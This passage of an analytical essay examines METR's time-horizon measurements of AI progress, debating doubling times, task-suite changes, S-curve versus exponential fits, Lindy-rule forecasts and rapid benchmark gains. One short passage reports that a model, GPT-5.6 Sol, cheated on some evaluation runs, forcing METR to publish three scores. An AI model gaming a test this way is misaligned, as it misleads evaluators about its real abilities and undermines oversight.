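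Barry's note also describes a problem that the correction did not fix. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve. Barry tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. He also tried other curves and methods on the real data, and the horizon estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 80%.

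### The series and its doubling times

The table combines values from METR's first suite, TH1, with values from TH1.1. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

| Model | Released | Suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | TH1 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | TH1 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | TH1 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | TH1.1 | 4 minutes |
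| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | TH1.1 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | TH1.1 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | TH1.1 | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | TH1.1 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | TH1.1, corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | TH1.1 | at least 16 h |

The individual estimates are imprecise. Kwa writes that METR's 95% intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, and that they have widened for the newest models. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the older task suite, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

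The long-run trend is much more certain than any single value. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 21,600-fold, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. If the value for either model were wrong by a factor of two, the count would change by only one doubling. The same error would matter much more over a single year with three or four doublings, and the debate about whether progress has sped up concerns periods of one to three years.

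METR's estimates of the doubling time depend strongly on where the trend line starts. METR (2026) published several estimates in January using the new suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, gives the latest estimate, using the newer suite TH2.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
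| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026, TH2 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The projected date for month-long tasks depends on which doubling time is used. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon needs 3.8 more doublings to reach 167 hours, about a month of working time. It would reach that length in early 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, or in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. The 2025 paper had projected 2030, based on a slower trend.

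If growth had been exponential at a fixed rate, the starting year would make little difference. The estimates suggest that the doubling time has shortened, but the figure of 89 days probably exaggerates the change. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, released a year apart, both have horizons of about four minutes. A line fitted from 2023 includes that flat year, while one fitted from 2024 includes only the rapid rise that followed. Several curves fit the points since 2019 about equally well, so it is unclear whether the doubling time changed abruptly, shortened gradually or followed some other pattern.

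### How the change of suite affected the trend

METR also changed its tasks between the first two estimates, which accounts for part of the faster rate. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the suite was becoming too easy for the best models. TH1.1 added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones.

A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on the task suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reported at the time that METR had measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On the newer suite, TH1.1, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, while GPT-4's fell from about five minutes to about four. These changes shorten the estimated doubling time between the two models' release dates from about six months to about five.

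METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series, partly because some were no longer available and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets models use tools. The 196-day figure therefore comes from a series that combines old and new estimates.

The new suite cannot explain the whole speed-up, however. Kwa writes that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months, and the older value for Claude Opus 4.5 already fits that rate. The March correction also has little effect on the trend. Lowering the latest value by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, and the horizon doubled more than six times between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.5.

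The commentary *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It noted that earlier hints of a speed-up had rested on only six data points. It also expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure also works out to about tenfold a year and shows no sign of that slowdown, though a trend fitted over a long period would take time to show one.

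### Few long tasks and rough human times

Barry thinks the greatest uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. Fewer than 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so only a few are long enough to test the best models.

About 15% of the tasks are public. When Barry excluded them, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. On three others, it rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

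One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 saw the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model seems especially good at optimization problems. Even so, a handful of tasks added almost five hours to the horizon.

The human times are rough too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. Errors of this size bias the results for the best models upwards, because tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have been overestimated, and the best models get credit for the full recorded length when they solve them. To estimate the effect, Barry capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. He also used a statistical method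 that adds further noise to the data and then extrapolates backwards. It suggested a reduction of about 30%, though he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

An error that stretched every task length by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged, as with undercounted Covid-19 cases, but an error confined to long tasks would change it. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in estimating their lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the recorded times were right up to an hour but twice the true length for longer tasks, the horizon would have risen from one hour to six, not twelve, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time over that year would have been about 134 days instead of 97. That is still shorter than the 2025 paper's 207 days,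 but roughly a third of the apparent speed-up would disappear.

By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite could no longer measure the best model's time horizon. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and it had too few for Claude Mythos Preview. METR therefore published a lower limit of 16 hours and called measurements above that length unreliable.

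OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it cheated on some runs. METR published three values for the model, depending on how it scored those runs. A longer suite would not settle how to score them. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do.

### How far the results apply to other work

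Time horizons differ greatly between fields. When METR applied its method beyond software, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. OpenAI found no correlation, in a set of paid freelance programming jobs, between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and Kwa says he still does not know why.

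Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most paid work. They have clear goals, and people and models can do them without knowing an existing codebase or consulting anyone. In its 2025 paper, METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features that make real work harder than a typical test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and says METR should have emphasized this result. This is a fair objection to reading the horizons as a measure of ordinary office work, but a low success rate at one date does not show how quickly the rate is rising, so it does not settle the doubling time.

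The trend could be too steep if models improve especially fast on tasks like METR's. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a program can grade, and METR's suite consists of such problems. Kwa also sees a risk of selection bias, because METR mostly designs tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do within a year or two. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using companies' internal data, that time horizons in real research work are far shorter than METR's and growing more slowly.

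### Difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes that multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten always makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the students' right and wrong answers. Here the tasks are the questions and the AI models are the students. Each task's difficulty is estimated mainly from which models pass it, so it can then be compared with how long the task takes humans.

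They found that a task's difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that passes half of the three-minute tasks is already close to passing half of the 30-minute tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger gain in ability, although both steps are tenfold. Multiplying task length by the same factor therefore doesn't always require the same gain in ability.

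Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. They compared its predictions with those from the version of METR's method that Barry had found to predict best, in which all models share one β. Their curve scored better on all 12 measures they tried. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models, so the reanalysis barely changes the latest horizons.

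Repeated attempts at a task provide less evidence about a model's ability than their number suggests, because a model that passes a task once will usually pass it again. If the attempts were independent, METR's method would imply that about 60% of the sets of eight attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth in the chart, and another of their results supports it. They rescaled the ability scores from their method to fit METR's axis and plotted them in place of time horizons. The scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR had fitted a straight line through the flat stretch, so its figures for models in that range are poor estimates of task length but good estimates of ability. The ability scores also show the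 faster growth since 2024, so the flat stretch does not explain it.

Each extra point on the ability scale multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by the same factor. The trend is roughly linear on this scale, as it is on the index in the invented example, and becomes exponential only when METR expresses it in hours.

Nguyen and Fithian expect the same problem to arise with longer tasks. Somewhere beyond a day of work, difficulty could again barely rise with task length, or it could rise unusually steeply, and METR's method would not reveal either. In the first case, a small gain in ability could move horizons from days to weeks. In the second, horizons could appear to stall while models kept improving.

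### The report of November 2026

METR moved into this range with TH2. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The doubling time of about 3.6 months is close to the 2025 pace on the older suites, so the faster growth is less likely to have been a quirk of one set of tasks. But the lengths of the new tasks are estimates, so Cunningham's concern about untimed tasks applies here too.

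The 2025 paper put the long-run doubling time at seven months. Newsroom America gives four months for METR's original plot, but that figure describes only recent models. A reader who compares 3.6 months with four rather than seven would miss most of the change.

Kinniment and colleagues were particularly interested in whether AI could automate AI research, and their report also covers work that depends on judgment. In one exercise, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

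Both exercises resemble the parts of research that a program cannot easily grade, such as choosing which question to pursue. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to these parts because it may take months to see that a choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

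The results show that a long horizon on software tasks does not guarantee good judgment about research, but they give no growth rate for that judgment. If METR's staff find none of the proposals useful, the count is zero whether the models are far below the standard or just short of it. To see a trend, METR would need to repeat the exercise with later models and grade the proposals on a finer scale.

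## An S-curve fitted to the same data

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of its time horizons, which assumes exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the same horizons in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. A later version for the machine learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

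*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the seven-month doubling time, also considered an S-curve. According to Ge and colleagues, an appendix to the paper puts the curve's inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

### The ceiling that the curve implies

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve is equivalent to

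h = K / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, t the model's release date, m the date of the inflection point, K the ceiling and s the steepness. The fitted values of K, s and m minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the measured horizons.

The S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point on 6 June 2025, which can be estimated from models released on either side of that date. METR gave OpenAI's o3, from April, a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, 1 hour 50 minutes, as tdo reported at the time. A straight line between them gives a height of 103 minutes on 6 June, and so a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. This figure could be off by perhaps 20 minutes because the fitted curve does not pass exactly through the data.

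METR had already measured a model above that ceiling when the paper appeared. On the same task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, 40% above the ceiling. The estimate was public by 3 January, when METR's David Rein discussed it in episode *47* (2026) of the podcast AXRP. The horizon data that Ge and colleagues used ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month as Opus 4.5. But the interval for Opus 4.5 starts at 1 hour 49 minutes, which is below the ceiling, so this one result does not refute the curve.

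Later models are harder to compare because METR changed its tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new estimates, uses the original suite only for models up to November 2025. According to METR's announcement, the newer suite, TH1.1, has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Changing the suite alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 56%, which would put it above the S-curve's ceiling without any improvement in the model.

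The ceiling was almost certainly too low, even on a fairer test that raises it by the same factor as the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon, from 3.4 to about 5.4 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, more than twice the raised ceiling. The interval Lee reports for it starts at 5 hours, so its horizon could be just under the ceiling, but Claude Mythos Preview then had a horizon of 16 hours or more. The new suite could explain these results only if it inflated the newest models' horizons much more than GPT-5's. The horizon of Opus 4.5, the only newer model with an estimate on both suites, rose by only 11%.

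### Minutes or logarithms

The S-curve and METR's line differ in how errors are weighted in the fit, as well as in shape. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves, in minutes. A curve that gives GPT-2 four seconds instead of two is off by a thirtieth of a minute. One that gives GPT-5 274 minutes instead of 137 is off by 137 minutes, and its squared error is about 17 million times as large. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models.

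An S-curve that matches a recent model can be far off for older ones. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 206 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025 can pass through the time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But it puts GPT-4 at about 20 seconds, when METR's first estimate was about five minutes, and GPT-2 at less than a thousandth of a second. Both errors are small in minutes but large in proportion, so the curve is a poor description of progress since 2019.

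Someone who wants to know how much work AI will take over next year has some reason to care most about the latest horizons. But METR's uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, from a second or two for GPT-2 to an hour or more for GPT-5. A fit in minutes therefore gives the most weight to the values with the largest errors, while a fit in logarithms weights all the values about equally.

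The evidence for a bend is also weak. Horizons rose by 27 minutes in the month between Grok 4 and GPT-5, then by only 25 minutes in the three and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most of the apparent slowdown comes from that last model. If the data had included Opus 4.5, the final step would have been upwards.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. The size of the errors implies that the horizons are in minutes, in which case the S-curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18. The researchers warn that the two fits are not directly comparable, because METR's curve minimizes a different error. METR's curve also has one fewer parameter. An exponential fitted to raw minutes would have an error below 340, though probably still above the S-curve's on these 15 models. Both reported errors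 come from the data used to fit the curves, so they show how closely each curve follows the past and don't measure how well it predicts.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. They think two technologies have driven progress. The first is the base model, which companies improved by using more data and larger models. The second is reasoning, which here means training a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Their formula multiplies the two:

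h = c × b(t) × (1 + g × r(t))

Here b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and c and g are constants. For models without reasoning, r counts as zero. If b and r both follow S-curves, progress in reasoning can keep the horizon growing after base ability has started to level off.

The fit puts the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024, two months after o1-preview, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The first date is consistent with reasoning taking over as base models slowed. The second is more than six months after the last model in the data, so it depends heavily on the assumption that reasoning follows an S-curve at all. The dates of epidemic peaks were hard to predict for a similar reason.

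This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at a doubling time of seven months gives about 5.6 hours by that date, or 8.8 hours after the same allowance for the new suite. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both figures in February, so horizons grew faster than both this model and METR's old exponential predicted. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November doesn't look like the start of a plateau either.

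Ge and colleagues tried other shapes for b and r too, and they treat the comparison as support for S-curves.

| Curve | What the fit optimizes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---:|
| Single S-curve | horizons | 27 |
| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | passes and failures on tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | passes and failures on tasks | 512 |
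| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | passes and failures on tasks | 2,875 |

A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomial pieces. The last row shows why these scores are weak evidence about shape. If g is close to zero, the product of two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's. The more flexible formula could have matched METR's error of 340, but its error was eight times as large. The product of two S-curves could also have matched the single S-curve's 27, but it scored 204. The researchers fitted these products to passes and failures on individual tasks, then scored them on something else, so the ranking partly reflects what each curve was fitted to.

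### What happens when S-curves are multiplied

The paper includes a theorem about why stacked technologies might look exponential before they level off. It considers k technologies whose abilities multiply. Each follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, and their inflection points are α apart, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Up to time 0, f grows roughly like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it keeps growing but more and more slowly. After the last inflection point, it stays between 1/4 and 1.

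We can work out the growth rate at any moment. A single S-curve σ grows at the rate 1 − σ, so it grows more slowly the closer it is to its ceiling. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add up. Every term in the sum falls over time, so the total falls too. With three technologies and inflection points at times 4, 8 and 12, the numbers are:

| Time | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---:|---:|---:|
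| 0 | 2.98 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 38 |

With many technologies and a short stretch of data, this could pass for exponential growth, because the growth rate would fall only slightly. But the rate can never rise. METR's measured doubling time shortened from about seven months in the 2025 paper to under four, which is the opposite of what the theorem describes.

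Rough estimates of how long tasks take people are unlikely to explain that shortening. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks whose length is only an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would take an average person longer than METR estimated, and true growth would be even faster.

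The formula that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows growth to speed up, unlike the one in their theorem, because it contains the factor "1 + g × r". While reasoning ability is close to zero, this factor stays near 1 and barely affects growth. As reasoning improves, the factor rises and the horizon grows faster for a while. The theorem leaves out the 1, which rules out the acceleration that a new technology brings.

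It also fixes the number of technologies in advance. Ge and colleagues recognize that the central question is whether more will arrive. They say METR's forecast assumes that new breakthroughs will keep coming, and that only someone who knows the field can judge whether to expect one as large as reasoning. One candidate for such a breakthrough may already be in use. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks much of the recent advance probably comes from combining language models with tools such as code interpreters and programs that check answers. He offers this as a reason not to panic, since it does not show that language models alone can keep improving. But if he is right, the combination is also an example of a new technology adding to growth.

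### Several shapes that fit equally well

The most useful test of a curve is how well it predicts data that wasn't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on METR's horizons and three other measures. It fitted eight types of curve to the early part of each series, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For METR's horizons, the best predictor was two exponentials, one for reasoning models and one for all other models.

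On the measures where progress sped up, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. This supports Ge and colleagues' decision to treat reasoning separately, but there was no sign that progress in reasoning was levelling off by April 2026. Epoch AI did not test their claim directly, because its eight curve shapes did not include an S-curve. It declined to name a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves also predicted well.

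*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on LessWrong, did include a curve with a ceiling. Its Bayesian analysis starts from a range of assumed values and uses the data to narrow it. Like Nguyen and Fithian, the author estimated each model's ability with item response theory, then tried four shapes for how ability grows over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. All four shapes fitted METR's TH1.1 data about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or of 125 years. The brackets show the range with a 95% probability if the shape is right.

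| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three shapes without a ceiling reach the one-month horizon within ten months of each other, and the 125-year horizon within two and a half years. These gaps are small compared with the difference between reaching a level and never reaching it. The post therefore supports Ge and colleagues' claim that data alone cannot rule out a plateau, but not the title of their ICML paper, since exponential growth fitted just as well as the S-curve.

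A METR researcher pointed out in the comments that the data go back to 2019, and guessed that only the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole series. The author added the older models and found that the four shapes still scored about the same. But none of them fit the change of pace around 2024 well, and this shared weakness partly explains the similar scores.

The definition of success changes the dates about as much as the shape of the trend does. If ability grows linearly, models would complete month-long tasks of typical difficulty 80% of the time in February 2029. For month-long tasks picked at random, which include some very hard ones, the date is October 2030. According to the post, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for such random tasks. METR's researchers replied that their method already reflects the spread in difficulty, and a statistician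 who works with METR used a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This dispute is about the current level of ability and doesn't settle the shape of the trend.

The author also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, often called a singularity. The estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it. Other forecasts of this kind have failed more plainly. A hyperbola fitted to METR's horizons in 2025 reached infinity in May 2026, but that month has passed and METR still reports finite horizons. The hyperbola had seemed to fit better than an exponential, but it was fitted to raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, the same mismatch as in Ge and colleagues' comparison. When both were fitted to raw horizons, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141.

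### Alexander's reply and the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander responded to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but objects to the assumption that it will do so just as someone is analysing it. He gives two other examples of this mistake. The UN kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power was about to stall. He considers Ge and colleagues' paper a better example than either, because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

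His examples show that people sometimes call a plateau too early, but not how often, because he chose cases where they were wrong. He also describes a case where growth did stop. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engines, each with its own limit, until they reached about 3,500 km/h and no country wanted to pay for the next generation. Someone who predicted a plateau at that point would have been right. This history resembles Ge and colleagues' stacked S-curves, in which growth ends when new technologies stop arriving.

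In the abstract of the ICML version, Ge and colleagues repeat that the inflection point has passed, and that they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are without making a rigorous forecast of their own. They also call for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts and better academic discussion. Their disclaimer is reasonable for the broad claim that growth may slow, but a dated inflection point implies a ceiling that models have since exceeded.

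Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Failing that, he recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting the trend from 2019, he estimates that AI progress will continue for another seven years on average, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The 22% follows from one assumption. Suppose a trend has lasted T years so far and will last L years in total. If we know nothing else, we can assume that we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, so that the share already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if L is less than T + s, which is the same as T/L being greater than T/(T + s). The chance of that is

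1 − T/(T + s) = s/(T + s)

For T = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance is one half when s equals T, so the median remaining time is seven years. The mean is infinite because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long trends. If "on average" referred to the mean, Alexander would need a distribution in which long trends are rarer. The standard choice with a mean of seven more years squares T/(T + s), the chance of lasting at least s more years, which raises the chance of an end within two years to 40%.

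The result also depends on when the trend began. Alexander mentions 2017, his date for GPT-1, as an alternative to 2019, and METR's data suggest a third date.

| Start of the trend | Years so far in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Median end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017, GPT-1 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024, faster growth | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

By Alexander's own wording, a trend's age should be counted from when it last changed shape. The trend with a seven-month doubling time ended around 2024, when growth sped up. The current pace has lasted only about two years, which gives a 50% chance that it changes within another two. That change could be a further acceleration, so the 50% is not the chance of a plateau. Counting from 2019 makes sense only for a looser question, such as whether AI will keep improving quickly at one rate or another.

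The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is doubtful too. A growing trend attracts more attention as it gets larger, so most people who ask when it will end ask late in its course. That would make an early end more likely than the formula suggests. Knowing what drives the trend could instead make an early end seem less likely. Alexander notes that forecasters who study those causes expect companies to be able to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years.

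Even near-term forecasts depend on the start date chosen for the trend. At METR's latest rate, going from the 12-hour horizon of February 2026 to a month of working time would take about 14 months. Under the Lindy rule, the trend has an 86% chance of lasting that long if it began in 2019 and a 64% chance if it began in 2024.

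## Test scores that stay near zero and then jump

Most results that AI companies announce are benchmark percentages, which, unlike time horizons, have a ceiling. Scores on several recent benchmarks rose from very low to nearly full marks in less than two years, and on one of them in about six months. Each jump came partly from better models and partly from how the test scores their work.

### From floor to ceiling on three benchmarks

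ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs puzzles that people can solve and AI models can't. In ARC-AGI-2, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of unpublished problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes it as research-level mathematics.

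The first ARC-AGI-3 score in the table comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The next three come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. The December scores, from Faisal's (2026) news report *ARC Prize 2026*, are less certain.

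| Benchmark | Date | Model or entry | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 (launch) | best reasoning models | under 10% | |
| | 2025 | competition winner | 24% | private tasks |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | |
| | December 2026 | competition winner | 91.25% | private tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 (launch) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | standard software |
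| | spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | standard software |
| | spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | standard software |
| | mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | standard software |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | standard software |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard software |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | OpenAI's memory features |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | standard software |
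| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | OpenAI's memory features |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original problems |
| | March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original problems |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | corrected problems |

ARC Prize published both of Astra's September scores on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

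OpenAI had already shown how much memory matters. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3% overall, compared with 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI reports a tripling in its title, so the two scores may not cover the same games.

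Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different tests, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. With memory features, it rose from about 38% to 99.9%, if OpenAI's run is comparable. Either is a large gain for one summer, but comparing 7.8% with 99.9% makes the gain look larger than it was in either setup.

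Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven in June 2026. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only about 60% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it had solved about 62% of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, but repairs to the test must account for some of the rise to Astra's 98%, a figure that comes from OpenAI.

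OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. There is no sign that this access helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

### Steady gains on a scale from 0 to 100

Steady improvement looks like an S-curve on a percentage scale, as in the invented example where a model's odds of success kept tripling. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% score means odds of 1 and a 90% score means odds of 9.

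The ARC-AGI-3 scores look different when we convert them to odds. This table uses only the standard harness.

| Step | Gain in percentage points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
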